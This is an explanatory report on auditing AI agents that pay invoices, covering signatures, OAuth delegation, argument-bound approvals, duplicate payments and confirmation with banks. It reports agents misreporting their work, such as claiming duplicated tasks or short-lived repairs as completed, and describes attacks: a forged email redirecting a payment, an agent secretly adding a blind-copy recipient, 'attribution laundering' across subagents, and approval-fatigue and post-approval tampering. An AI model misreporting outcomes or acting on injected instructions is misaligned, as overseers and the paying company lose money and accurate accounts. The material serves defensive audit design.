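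A workload identity may be too coarse for auditing agents. If the rent job and several copies of the agent run inside the same service, they may all share one identity. Errico therefore distinguishes the person the agent acts for, the service account it uses, and the particular agent instance and conversation. The AIMS draft on agent authentication also treats agents as workloads, but with authority that somebody delegated to them.

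Surapani and colleagues recommend that the register name the instance, its operator, the person or process that authorised it, its tools and the period of validity. They also recommend that when operators stop using an agent, they keep its entry and mark it as retired. If the furniture maker deleted the entry in October, an auditor examining the September payments the following spring would find a valid signature from an unknown key.

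On the open web, an agent often visits a site whose owner has never heard of its operator. An IETF working group called Web Bot Auth is developing a scheme for this case. On 1 September 2026 it adopted a first working-group draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), which is still some way from being a standard. The operator publishes its public keys at an https address. The agent signs each request and includes that address, and the site fetches the keys to check the signature.

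A valid signature proves that whoever signed the covered parts of the message held the private key for a public key published at that address. Meunier and Major add that the signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

The draft requires a signature to cover only the name of the site, the address of the keys and the signature's own parameters, such as its creation and expiry times. A signature that covers only these parts remains valid for any method, path or body sent to that site until it expires, and the recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. If the accounts agent signed its requests to the bank this way, someone who captured the signature from a balance enquiry at 09:00 could attach it to a payment order at 15:42.

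An agent can also sign the method, the path and a hash of the body. Meunier and Major do not require the hash because most automated traffic only reads pages, and requiring it would make every agent hold back each request body until it had computed the hash. A signature covering all these parts would be good evidence that the agent issued a payment request, but the minimum signature would be weak evidence.

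In October 2025, Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, wrote to the IETF's HTTP working group that he and Jonathan Hoyland feared RFC 9421 signatures might not be secure enough for Web Bot Auth. They proposed tying each signature to the TLS connection that carries it. The September draft works only at the level of the web request and relies on expiry times and the parts of the request that are signed to limit reuse of a signature.

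Several of Meunier and Major's rules help an auditor. They forbid shared secrets, partly because these make auditing difficult, and advise operators to give separate keys and key directories to agents they want to tell apart. A site also has to look up a key together with the address that published it. Otherwise, an attacker could sign with his own key, state another operator's address and have the site attribute the request to that operator. Operators remove old keys from their directories, so a site that expects an audit should keep a copy of each key and the address it came from.

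### The user and the agent in one token

The agent pays invoices on the finance manager's authority. If its token names only her, the bank cannot distinguish the agent's payments from those she makes herself. RFC 8693, the OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another, provides a field for identifying the agent. The harness sends the authorisation server two tokens, one representing the manager and the other representing the agent. The server returns a new token with the manager's name in the "sub" (subject) field and the agent's name in the "act" (actor) field.

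The standard calls this delegation. A server may also leave the actor out, which the standard calls impersonation because the receiving system then treats the agent as if it were the manager. When the agent passes work to a subagent, the server can nest the original agent inside the subagent, which becomes the outermost actor. Of these actors, only the outermost affects whether a system allows a request. The inner ones are included only for information, which is useful to an auditor.

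Suppose the bank stops using the shared secret. The manager's desktop program, the rent job and the agent each get their own key and token, and the bank logs the subject, the actor and a short hash of the key, known as its thumbprint.

| Field in the bank's log | The manager pays by hand | The rent job pays | The agent pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | accounts-office | accounts-office | accounts-office |
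| Subject | finance-manager | finance-manager | finance-manager |
| Actor | (none) | rent-job | accounts-agent |
| Key thumbprint | 7f2a | c91e | 40bd |

The actor field identifies who paid the timber merchant, provided that the token works only with the agent's key. Anyone who copied a bearer token could make a payment that the bank would log under "accounts-agent". The thumbprint rules this out because the bank has checked a proof from the agent's key.

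The thumbprint alone would also distinguish the payers, but the auditor would then need a register to learn that 40bd was the agent's key. The actor field provides that information in a token that the authorisation server vouches for. The bank has to start logging these fields before the payment, because nobody can determine afterwards which payer issued the request from a log that lacks them. Nian and colleagues proved this for missing fields in general.

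### What a valid signature leaves open

Even if the signature covers the whole order and the register assigns the signing key, 40bd, to the accounts agent, someone may have stolen the key. A hardware module that never releases its key makes theft harder, but Fett and colleagues note that an attacker who can run code inside the client can use the key without extracting it while the client is online.

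The client chooses the time stated in a DPoP proof, so it can sign proofs in advance with future dates. Fett and colleagues imagine a bank employee who makes a supply of them on an office computer and uses them later on a machine outside the bank's audit controls. A valid proof would then no longer show the bank that the sender has the key. To prevent this, the bank can require each proof to contain a recent, unpredictable value that the bank chose.

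Even if the signing key has not been compromised, the signature comes from the harness, because the model only produces text. If the model asks for a payment of 4,800.00 euros and a fault in the harness drops the decimal point, the harness will sign an order for 480,000 euros and the signature will be valid. If the bank doesn't answer, the harness may also send the order again, so that one tool call results in two payments. The auditor can detect either fault only by comparing the signed orders with a copy of the model's reply that the harness did not write.

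A subagent may have issued the request. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that delegates a task to another, which uses a third-party skill (a packaged set of instructions or code) to call an outside service. The log contains the second agent's call, but not that the first agent delegated the task or that the second agent chose the skill during the run. If a subagent uses its parent's key, the bank's log will show the payment as the parent's. An operator can avoid this by giving every subagent its own key and an actor entry in its token.

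The agent may also have followed instructions from someone outside the company. If it pays an account listed in a forged email, every link from the model to the bank is intact, and the evidence correctly shows that the agent issued the payment. In HANSARD, the recorder labels each piece of text with its source as it reaches the model, and the agent cannot change the label. An auditor can then see that the account number came from an incoming email. However, Sardianos and colleagues cite evidence that content marked as untrusted still influences agents, so the label doesn't protect the agent.

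### Issuing, intending and being responsible

The agent issued the payment to the forger, but it would be odd to say that it intended to pay a forger, because everything it had read described the account as the merchant's. A signature is not evidence of intention, and the agent's own explanation is weak evidence. HANSARD stores such explanations as things that need explaining themselves, and does not use them as evidence for findings about causes.

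To find causes, Sardianos and colleagues propose to replay the run many times from recorded model settings and tool responses, leave out one agent at a time, and measure how often the harm still occurs. They define v(X) as the fall in the probability of harm when the replay leaves out X, which can be one agent or several. An index then compares the effect of removing all the agents together with the sum of their separate effects:

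ρ = (v(all agents) − sum of v(each agent)) / v(all agents)

Suppose one subagent reads the forged email and another makes the payment, and neither can do the other's job. Removing either one prevents the loss, so each has an effect of 1, the joint effect is also 1, and ρ is (1 − 2) / 1 = −1. If instead two interchangeable subagents could each have read the email and paid, removing one does not prevent the loss, because the other makes the payment. Both separate effects are then 0, the joint effect is 1, and ρ is 1.

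In the second case, the outcome would still have happened if either agent alone had been absent, so a simple test of whether each agent was necessary would clear both. Sardianos and colleagues call the deliberate use of this arrangement "attribution laundering". Their index reveals the pattern but does not apportion blame between the agents, and they cite a study with human subjects in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgements.

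They report cause, responsibility and accountability separately, and require corroboration across organisations before a finding names the person or organisation behind an agent. The furniture maker may well have to answer for the loss in both cases, perhaps because it let an agent take account numbers from incoming email. An auditor would look for evidence of that in the furniture maker's payments policy, its contract with the bank and the decisions of whoever set the agent up.

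## Showing that a valid authorisation covered the exact action

Once an auditor has tied the order for 4,800 euros to the accounts agent, she has to find the permission for it. A valid token in the bank's log is not enough, because a genuine token may belong to another agent, may have expired a minute earlier or may allow payments only to a different account. The payment was authorised only if all of these conditions hold:

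| Condition | Record that settles it | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted server issued the grant, and its signature is valid | The grant, and the list of keys the bank trusted that day | The authorisation server and the bank |
| The approver was entitled to approve | The approver's sign-in and approval, and the list of approvers then in force | The authorisation server and whoever appoints approvers |
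| The approval came before the payment | Time of approval and time the order arrived | The authorisation server and the bank |
| The grant was still valid when the payment ran | Expiry time, log of revoked grants, and time of execution | The authorisation server and the bank |
| The right agent presented the grant | Proof made with that agent's key | The bank |
| The grant allows this operation | Operations listed in the grant, and the order | The authorisation server and the bank |
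| The grant covers every effect-setting argument | Accounts and amounts in the grant, and the order as it arrived | The authorisation server and the bank |
| The grant had uses left | A count of uses that links each payment to its grant | The gateway or bank that enforces the grant |

OAuth lets a program obtain a token on its own behalf, and such a token passes every technical test even though no person was involved. The policy in Zhao's constructed email case therefore accepts only grants that a signed-in person approved. To establish whether that person had the right to approve, an auditor needs the company's own records, such as the finance manager's spending limit on the day.

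The sequence of events can also be uncertain. For one email in Zhao's case, the authorisation server logged the approval at 10:02:11 and the mail gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. If the two clocks differed by five seconds, those times would not prove that the approval came first. A signed order that includes the grant's identifier is better evidence, provided that nobody can guess the server's identifiers, because the agent could not have included the identifier before the server generated it.

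A bank that checks a signed token without contacting the authorisation server will accept it until it expires, even if the server has since revoked the grant. If the manager withdraws her approval at 15:41 and the bank accepts the order at 15:42, the payment is unauthorised although the bank checked the token correctly. The policy should define when a payment counts as executed, since the money may move days after the bank accepts the order.

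### From scopes to arguments

An ordinary OAuth scope, such as "payments", contains no account number or amount that an auditor could compare with the order. RFC 9396, an OAuth standard from 2023 called Rich Authorization Requests, adds a structured field for such details. The harness requests permission from the authorisation server to pay 4,800 euros to a stated account. The server shows these details to the finance manager and, if she agrees, attaches them to the grant. The bank can then compare each value with the order, and an auditor can repeat the comparison months later.

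A request often passes through several services within a company before it leaves. Transaction tokens, which an IETF working group has been developing, are short-lived signed tokens that preserve the details of the original request as it moves between these services. They work among systems under one organisation's control, so they could help an auditor follow the order from the harness to the furniture maker's gateway. The bank would not normally receive one.

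A grant can also contain a hash of the arguments. Both sides must then format the arguments the same way, because 4800 and 4800.00 would produce different hashes, as would the same fields in a different order. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), a study of attacks on approval steps, reports this problem in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. The toolkit formats decimal numbers the way Python does, so three of five sample numbers would have produced a different hash in a checker written in another language. This kind of error makes an authorised payment look unauthorised, which is safer than the reverse. An auditor also needs the original arguments to learn what the manager approved, and a hash cannot express a limit such as "up to 5,000 euros".

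Payment law offers a precedent for tying permission to an action's arguments. Kodathala and colleagues note that under European rules from 2018, the code that authenticates a remote payment must be specific to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and a change to either makes the code void. Someone who steals a code for sending 4,800 euros to a timber merchant cannot use it to send 48,000 euros to himself. Other actions have more arguments that matter, such as an email's attachments and any blind-copied recipients.

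### Why a click is not a grant

Suppose the agent asks in its chat window whether to pay the timber merchant, the manager clicks "approve", and the harness logs the click. The log entry is a confirmation. The operator's own software wrote this entry, which is the only record of the approval, and the authorisation server was not involved.

The AI Identity Management System (AIMS), a draft whose version 00 an IETF working group published in September 2026, makes the same distinction. Its lead authors, Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho (2026), had published a similar framework in February, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, which proposed applying existing standards such as OAuth to agents instead of defining new protocols. According to section 10.7 of AIMS, which Zhao quotes, local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and a system must bind them to a grant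 from the authorisation server. The section acknowledges that interactions with the user during a run may need further specification.

Section 11 of AIMS, a draft that is still in progress and creates no legal duty, requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. One field records the action requested, but none records the arguments that determine its effect. A log could therefore meet the requirement by recording that the agent requested a payment, without the account or the amount. Zhao proposes adding the arguments to the minimum fields and binding each approval to them.

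Zhao's Corollary 2 shows why a confirmation alone is not enough for an auditor. Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each payment, including its account and amount, and no independent record shows this approval for one payment. The records would be the same whether the manager approved that payment or the harness logged a click that nobody made, so a sound rule cannot return "supported", as with the unlogged forty-first payment. The same applies if the server logged an approval without the account number.

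The corollary assumes, generously, that an approval the server records for a signed-in account came from the account's holder. If the manager left her computer unlocked and a colleague used it to approve the payment, an auditor who follows the model will attribute the approval to the manager.

Most agent software produces only confirmations. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten runtimes, the frameworks developers use to build agents, and by their reading none creates an approval record that a third party could verify. The runtimes store approvals as unsigned flags in the run's saved state. A confirmation may also come from the wrong person. In a security exercise that Kodathala and colleagues cite, two agents rightly distrusted a suspicious email, but then tried to verify the owner by asking for confirmation through his chat account, which might itself have been compromised.

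### Approving the effect of a call

A grant that covers every argument of a tool call may not determine what the call does. The accounts agent might ask to pay "supplier 17", leaving the harness to look up the account number just before it sends the order. Similarly, a file path may be a link to another file. The approver should therefore approve what the arguments resolve to, such as the account number for a payment.

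Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up) that works this way. It runs on a separate computer that the agent cannot control, and handles a risky call as follows:

1. The gateway converts the call into a description of its effect in a fixed format, with the operation, all arguments, every recipient or account, the agent and an expiry time. It refuses arguments that the tool's definition does not list.
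2. It composes an approval card from that description. The agent's own explanation appears only in a separate box marked as untrusted.
3. The approver's phone signs a value derived from the hash of the description, using a passkey, a private key held on the device.
4. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the description it stored. If the agent sends the call again with different arguments, the gateway refuses it.

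An auditor can check that signature later, but the phone does not display what it signs, so the signature does not prove that the approval page showed the right account. Kodathala and colleagues used a program for analysing security protocols to prove that ASU executes only the effects that the approver has authorised. The proof assumes that she decides from the card and ignores the agent's explanation, that nobody else can register a phone in her name, and that the page shows the effect that the phone signs. Whenever they dropped one of these assumptions, the program found an attack.

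They also ran 27,108 scripted trials with simulated approvers. When an approval named only the run or session, the attacker succeeded every time, whether by changing the arguments afterwards, reusing the approval, extending it to a new recipient or redirecting a file link. None of these attacks succeeded against ASU.

The gateway's card helped approvers most when the agent misdescribed its action. In one test, a user asked an agent to email a report to the boss, and the agent added a blind copy to an attacker's address. Fifteen language models acted as approvers, as models already do for some deployed agents. All fifteen approved the email when they saw only the agent's description, but refused it when they saw the card. Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30% when shown the agent's descriptions and 98% when shown the cards.

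With the cards, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests, up from none, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text that looked wrong. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. With a simulated approver who sometimes overlooked differences, 20% of attacks succeeded when the card showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6% when it showed every argument.

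No people took part in these experiments, so they do not measure how often a finance manager would notice a changed account number. In a further set of simulated attacks, 54% succeeded when the approver saw only the agent's false description. ASU's card cut this to 3% when the approver compared it with the task, but did not lower the rate when the approver believed the agent's explanation. For an auditor, the advantage of approving on a phone is the signature. Signing on a phone did not stop more attacks than a trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer, because no experiment tampered with that computer's display.

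### Changes between approval and execution

An action's arguments can change between approval and execution. Kodathala and colleagues could test eight approval mechanisms for whether the approved arguments were the ones that ran. Three passed, four failed, and the eighth resisted changes made through its public interface but not changes made directly to its stored session. Two of the runtimes that failed, LangGraph and Agno, execute whatever arguments are in the saved state when the run resumes, so someone with access to that state can replace the account number after the manager has approved the payment. In five runtimes, rolling back the saved state let one approval execute the same action twice. An approval log from such a system may accurately record what the manager approved and still describe a different payment from the one the bank received.

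One remedy is to check the approval again at the moment of the action. In a design by Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, a small program called an adapter holds the only credential for the external system. Before it acts, it verifies four things:

- The run passed through the required approval step.
- The decision used the policy version and the approval records that the system fixed at the start.
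- The hash of the object about to take effect matches the one in the approval.
- If the system is reusing an earlier approval, a new record links it to the original, and the circumstances match.

If the reviewer edited the object, the record contains the hashes of the original, the edit and the result. An auditor can therefore find out what the reviewer approved and under which rules. Because the policy is fixed at the start, a payment that began at 15:40 can still go through under the old version if the furniture maker tightens its payments policy at 15:41.

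Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design on 271,035 records of code reviews, translations and writing suggestions. They could reproduce the stored hash of every reviewed object that was on record. The check for missing approval steps made no errors on 999 artificial workflows. However, the real records contained no proof of the reviewers' credentials, and nobody compared the design with a working approval system.

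*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, offers permits for single calls. Each permit specifies the operation, the exact arguments and the stored values they came from, so if the agent generates identical text again, it needs a new permit. The system uses up the permit before it runs the tool and does not restore it if the call fails. Shivakumar and colleagues prove that each permit leads to at most one attempt, assuming that calls run one at a time and cannot bypass the check. In their tests, the system rejected reused permits. Their 120-run trials with live language models did not use permits, so the results do not show how permits perform with real agents.

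A permit is used up even if the call fails, so a used permit is evidence of an attempt but does not prove that a payment happened. Shivakumar and colleagues also show why an auditor needs to know which grant each payment used. Suppose one grant allows a single payment to the furniture maker's haulier, and the next allows one to the timber merchant. Someone widens the first grant to cover either supplier, and the system always uses the first grant that fits. If the agent pays the timber merchant first, it uses up the widened grant, and the haulier's payment then fails. The agent could also pay the timber merchant twice, and an auditor who only looked for a suitable grant for each payment would find one for both.

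None of these checks detects changes made elsewhere. If a bookkeeper pays the invoice by hand at 15:41, the agent's order at 15:42 still matches its grant, and the merchant is paid twice. Kodathala and colleagues mention a design, AID-Guard, that also rechecks the state of the receiving system before the action takes effect.

### The right amount and the wrong account

These details determine the verdict on the timber invoice. The merchant's account ends in 2210. After reading the forged email, the agent paid 4,800 euros to an account ending in 8834. The payments policy requires the manager's prior grant for that account and amount. Assume that the grant log contains every grant for the period:

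| What the log contains | Finding for the payment to 8834 |
|---|---|
| A grant for "payments", with no account or amount | Breach, because the policy requires a grant that names both |
| A grant for 4,800 euros to 2210 | Breach, because no grant covers 8834 |
| A grant for 4,800 euros, from a server that does not log account numbers | Undecidable, because the manager may have approved either account |
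| A grant for 4,800 euros to 8834, approved after the forged email arrived | No breach |

The first and third rows may look alike in a log. In the first, the grant had no account number, which breaks the policy. In the third, the grant may have had one that the server failed to record. If the bank kept the token, the auditor may be able to read the account number in it.

In the last row, the fraud has succeeded even though every condition for a valid authorisation holds. The manager saw the forger's account number on the card and approved it, perhaps because she did not remember the merchant's. Surapani and colleagues propose that the system consider both who passed authority to whom and where the content that prompted an action came from before it permits that action. By that test, a new account number from an outside email should not be enough to redirect a payment, whoever approves it.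 The furniture maker could write this into its policy by requiring someone to confirm new bank details by telephone, and an auditor could then ask for the record of that confirmation.

### Authority that passes through several agents

Suppose the manager's grant goes to the accounts agent, which hands the payment to a subagent. For each handover, the auditor now has to check whether the agent passing on the authority held it at that time, whether it passed on no more than it held, and whether the recipient is the one that used it. Surapani and colleagues describe a well-formed chain as one in which authority can only narrow at each step. If the accounts agent may pay the timber merchant up to 5,000 euros, its subagent cannot legitimately hold a grant for 6,000.

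If every handover goes through the authorisation server, its log contains both records needed for this check, the original grant and the narrower one made from it. The bank probably did not check the whole chain, because only the outermost actor in the token affects its decision. Zhao cites a 2025 position paper in which South and colleagues argue for authenticated delegation, which would let outsiders verify who authorised an agent to act.

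Limits on the number or total value of payments are harder to preserve. If the accounts agent gives two subagents a copy of a grant for one payment, each can make a payment that looks authorised on its own, so the bank or gateway has to count both against the original grant. Surapani and colleagues point out that chains can also branch and merge, which complicates the counting. They consider limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

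### Signed payment mandates

Some payment companies are trying to create authorisations that a merchant or bank can check without relying on the buyer's systems. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the user views a mandate for a particular purchase on a trusted display, then signs it, usually with a key held in hardware. For purchases made while the user is away, an open mandate sets constraints such as the permitted payee and a budget.

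Kodathala and colleagues attacked version 0.2.0 of Google's reference implementation. Its checks rejected every attempt to alter the amount or redirect the payment. The weaknesses were in the surrounding software. A sample approval card showed the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, but not the identifier the mandate was tied to, so two different payees could look the same. The budget in an open mandate limited total spending only if the company using the protocol kept a running total. Without one, two payments that were each below the budget both went through, even if their sum exceeded it.

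The card networks' schemes differ in what the user signs. Mastercard's 2026 Verifiable Intent specification records the user's authorisation as a chain of signed constraints. Visa has published a design in which a risky request prompts the user to approve it on another device by signing a summary of it. An auditor could check the payment only against the details in that summary. Visa released the design as a defensive publication, which puts an idea on public record so that others cannot patent it. Its publication does not show that anyone uses the design.

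*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent commerce, found no widely adopted reference implementation of AP2 as of early 2026. The survey judged the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo the most mature of the schemes it compared, because it was already running on a live network. Coinbase's x402, which also had early users, lets a server answer a request with a price, which the agent can pay without asking anyone. A record of such a payment can prove that the agent paid, but an auditor would need other evidence that it was authorised to.

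### One approval for many payments

If the furniture maker's agent pays forty invoices a month, the manager could approve each one separately or all of them together. Separate approvals may not be safer, because people who receive many requests may stop reading them. In a simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, each request made the approver more likely to approve the next one carelessly. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the system never asked for approval, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. The ranking of these policies depended on the assumed rate of fatigue, so the figures are weak evidence for any one of them. Attackers can also cause fatigue deliberately by making repeated requests, which wore down the simulated approver in 45% to 60% of trials even when the number of requests was limited.

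Zhao prefers approving a bounded batch through the authorisation server to approving each action separately in the agent's interface. If the manager approves a list of forty invoices with an account number and an amount for each, every payment still has a grant that covers its arguments. If the manager instead approves payments of up to 5,000 euros to any supplier on the company's list, the auditor also needs the version of the list that was in force and a record of who could change it. If the agent can edit the list, a forged email can lead to a payment that the grant covers.

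Broader approvals also make a careless decision more harmful. ASU lets a user approve similar actions in advance, with a fixed recipient and limits on the amount, number of uses and time. Offering this option raised one attack's success rate against a careless simulated approver from 30% to 70%, because a single click also covered later actions. But it cut the rate from 20% to zero for an approver who read the cards but sometimes missed a changed recipient.

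Rules that skip approval for supposedly harmless cases carry a similar risk. Bindschaedler and colleagues applied such a rule to short, low-risk translations. In roughly 63% of the cases the rule skipped, the human reviewer had originally made changes. The researchers could at least use their records to trace the disagreements to that rule.

For the furniture maker, the itemised list is probably the best compromise. The manager only has to review the invoices once, when she can compare them with one another, and the agent has no choice of account or amount.

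An approval record cannot show what the manager understood. The guarded-commit design stores what the system showed her and the version of the software that displayed it, which is more than most systems keep. This lets an auditor establish that the correct account number was on the screen, but not that she read it or compared it with an earlier invoice. Timing can show that she did not check the list, since a person cannot check forty account numbers in three seconds. Half an hour between opening the list and approving it is much weaker evidence that she did check it, because she may have been doing something else.

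## Showing that the receiving system accepted and carried out the action

An order can come from the right agent, match its grant in every detail and still have no effect. Suppose the accounts agent has sent the approved order, for 4,800 euros to the merchant's account ending in 2210. The bank deals with the order in stages, and the agent might report the invoice as paid after any of them:

| Stage | What has happened | Record that shows it |
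|---|---|---|
| Sent | The order has left the harness | Gateway log |
| Received | The bank's server has the whole order | The bank's log of incoming requests |
| Accepted for processing | The bank has checked the order and put it in a queue | Payment order with a number |
| Committed | The bank has debited the furniture maker's account | Ledger entry |
| Settled | The money has reached the merchant's bank | Settlement record, or the merchant's statement |
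| Reversed | A later entry has returned the money | Second ledger entry |

Other systems have fewer stages. A database commits a changed record almost immediately and has no settlement stage. A mail server may accept a message and then receive a rejection from the recipient's server minutes later.

A claim about payments therefore has to specify a stage of the payment process. The ledger entry is the relevant record for a claim that the agent made no unapproved payments, but the merchant will want to know whether the money arrived. Reversing a payment doesn't erase the earlier stages. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, a study of agents that repeat actions by mistake, still counts a double charge if the agent later refunds it.

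### What a response establishes

The harness learns about these stages mainly from the bank's response, which begins with a status code from HTTP, the protocol of the web.

| Response | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (OK) | The server handled the request and reported success | Which stage "success" refers to, and whether every part of the request took effect |
| 202 (Accepted) | The server took the request for later processing | Whether it will ever carry the request out |
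| 400 (Bad Request) | The server refused the request in that form | Whether another attempt succeeded |
| 500 (Internal Server Error) | Something went wrong inside the server | Whether the fault came before or after the action |
| Timeout | The harness stopped waiting | Whether the request arrived, and whether the server has acted or still will |

*2××*, a reference page on status codes, quotes the HTTP standard's description of the 202 response as "intentionally noncommittal". The server may still refuse the request when it processes it. HTTP has no standard way to report that later outcome, as *202 Accepted* explains, so a service has to provide another way, such as a status page or an email. If the harness never checks the status page, the trace will end with an accepted order even if the bank rejected it two hours later.

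A 200 response can also be misleading, because a server may return it after applying only some parts of a request. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) describe this problem in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. If the furniture maker sent forty invoices as one batch, the bank could return 200 after entering only thirty-eight.

The response is what the agent sees, and the effect is the change in the receiving system. Most agent software treats the response as an accurate account of the effect. When an agent pays invoices through a bank, for example, an auditor should prefer the bank's own records to the copy of the response in the trace, because the harness made that copy and the operator could alter it. If the bank signed its responses, that would prevent alteration, but a signed response would still describe only the moment when the bank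 sent it. It also covers a single request, so it can't show that the bank paid the same invoice twice. Within the bank, the ledger is better evidence than the log of responses, because a program can send "success" just before it fails to save the payment.

### One invoice and two possible payments

Suppose the harness sends the order at 15:42 and gets no answer within thirty seconds. The order may have got lost on the way. The bank may have paid, but its response got lost. Or the order may be waiting in a queue, and the bank will pay at 15:45. The trace shows the same timeout in all three cases.

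If the order got lost, the agent has to send it again or the merchant will not get his money. If the bank has already paid or is about to, a second order means the merchant receives 9,600 euros in total.

Checking the bank's list of payments before sending an order prevents a double payment if the first payment is already on the list, but not if the first order is still in the queue. Li proves that no amount of checking solves this problem for a service that can't recognise a repeated order. An agent that always gets the invoice paid when the first order is lost must send a second order within some time T, because nothing else can pay the merchant. Suppose the first order is instead delayed by longer than T plus the time a payment takes to appear on the list. Until the agent sends the second order, it sees exactly what it would see if the first had been lost, so it sends the second order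 and the bank pays twice.

If the bank guarantees a maximum delay, the agent can wait until that delay and the list's lag have both passed, check the list once, and act safely. According to Li, few services publish such a limit.

The usual remedy is to make the order safe to repeat. An operation is idempotent if making the same request several times has the same intended effect as making it once. MDN's *Idempotent*, a reference entry for web developers, notes that the HTTP method POST, which payment orders normally use, is not guaranteed to be idempotent. Under the HTTP standard, as summarised in ApyHub's *What Is an Idempotent Request?*, programs should therefore not repeat a POST automatically unless they know that repeating it is safe or can tell that the original never took effect.

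An idempotency key makes a POST request safe to repeat. The harness attaches a unique value to the order and reuses it if it sends the order again. The bank stores the value with the result, and if it receives the value again, it returns the stored result instead of making another payment. If the retry arrives before a delayed original, the bank treats the original as the repeat. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2022), an IETF draft, proposed a standard request header for this value. Stripe, the payment company whose rules Li copied for a simulated billing service, also rejects a request that reuses a key with different details, so an agent can't change the amount under a key it has already used.

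Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute their key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. If the software recomputed the key for a retry in the next window, the bank would treat the retry as a new order. Two genuine payments of the same amount to the same merchant within one window would share a key, and the bank would make only one of them. A key based on the invoice number avoids both errors.

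Li used LIMBO, a set of six simulated services whose requests could fail in twelve ways, to measure how much keys help. Nine recent models did tasks such as billing customers or announcing a software release, and Li compared 25,930 runs with a ledger of what the services had done. When a quick check could show that an action had gone through, the leading models, told to do everything exactly once, repeated it in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56%. When every service accepted keys, agents attached them in 98% of runs, and the overall rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Li caused the faults on purpose, so these figures don't show how often agents repeat actions in ordinary use.

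In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. When the client software retried requests automatically without notifying the model, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. With automatic retries like these, a trace could contain one tool call for two orders.

An auditor has an advantage over the agent here, because by the time she looks, weeks later, no order is still on its way. If the harness sent orders at 15:42 and 15:43, the bank's records might contain any of these combinations:

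| Orders in the bank's request log | Ledger | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 15:43 only | One payment | The first order never arrived, and the retry paid the invoice |
| Both, with the same key | One payment | The bank recognised the repeat |
| Both, with different keys or none | Two payments | The merchant received 9,600 euros |
| Both, with different keys or none | Two payments and a refund | The bank paid twice, and somebody later returned one payment |
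| Both | No payment | The bank rejected both orders, and their status should give the reason |

The ledger alone may not show whether a payment was duplicated, because two payments of 4,800 euros to one merchant could be for two invoices. Each order therefore needs an invoice number or the identifier of its grant. The request log also helps to find the cause of a double payment. If the harness signed each order with a fresh nonce, two different nonces point to a retry by the harness, while two copies with the same nonce suggest that the network delivered one order twice.

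### Getting evidence from the receiving system

Few auditors can walk into a bank's computer room. They have to rely on what the service offers its customers:

| Method | What the auditor gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exported audit log | The requests and results that the service recorded for an account | Whoever makes the export chooses the period and filters, and could edit the file |
| Transaction lookup | The current status of one order | It finds only orders whose numbers she already has |
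| Callback, a message that the service sends when the status changes | News of later stages, such as rejection or settlement | It goes to the operator's server, which may miss it, lose it or alter the stored copy |
| Reading back the changed state | The balance, record or file as it is now | It doesn't show who made the change, how often, or what happened in between |

With each method, the strength of the evidence depends partly on who obtains it. If the furniture maker's IT department downloads an export and forwards it, the company being audited has had a chance to alter it. The export is much better evidence if the bank sends it straight to the auditor or signs it with a private key. Services often protect callbacks with a secret that they share with the customer, so the furniture maker could have written the message itself.

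Reading back the record seems the simplest method, but its result depends on what is checked. In one task by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues, an agent had to enter an invoice in a table. Checking only that the row exists would succeed even if the amount was missing, so their check also compares the invoice number and the amount. It can return "unknown" as well as true or false, because some systems take time to show a change. In LIMBO, sent emails became visible only after two minutes, and one social network offered no list of posts.

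A reading can also be correct when taken but out of date a second later. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) had agents repair faults in running business software, then tested each repair under continued traffic and checked that it survived a restart or a return of the fault's trigger. In one experiment, a process beyond the agent's reach restored a database fault about once a second, making it impossible to fix. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as resolved after its test entry succeeded in the short gap before the fault came back. On the ordinary version of the task, the agent repaired the fault in all 17 runs and reported this correctly.

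Fu and colleagues present the experiment as evidence about their testing method, not about agents, since they had altered both the task and the reporting tool. The experiment also covers only one model configuration. But short-lived repairs were common in their main benchmark too. Of 1,948 failed runs, 782 contained a change that was in place when the agent declared success but did not last. An auditor can guard against this by reading the state again after the events that could undo the change. For a payment, that means checking again once the bank's deadlines for rejecting or returning it have passed.

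### Confirmation in financial auditing

Financial auditors can obtain evidence from a company's bank without relying on the company. ISA 505, the international standard on external confirmations, requires the auditor to control the request by deciding what to ask and whom, sending it herself and receiving the written reply directly. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's AS 2310 requires auditors to confirm cash held by a third party or look directly at information the third party maintains.

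For the timber invoice, the auditor could seek confirmation by writing to the bank to ask whether it debited 4,800 euros on that day and to which account. The equivalent of direct access would be her own read-only login to the bank's records. Either way, she needs to find the bank's address independently. Banks commonly provide test versions of their interfaces, which return order numbers but move no money. If someone had connected the harness to the test version, every entry in its trace could look normal, and a lookup at the address in the harness's settings would confirm a payment that never happened.

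The standards also distinguish positive confirmation requests, which ask the bank to reply in every case, from negative ones, which ask it to reply only if it disagrees. Auditors give silence after a negative request less weight than a reply, because the bank may never have read the request. Many operators similarly assume that an agent's payment order went through unless they receive an error message.

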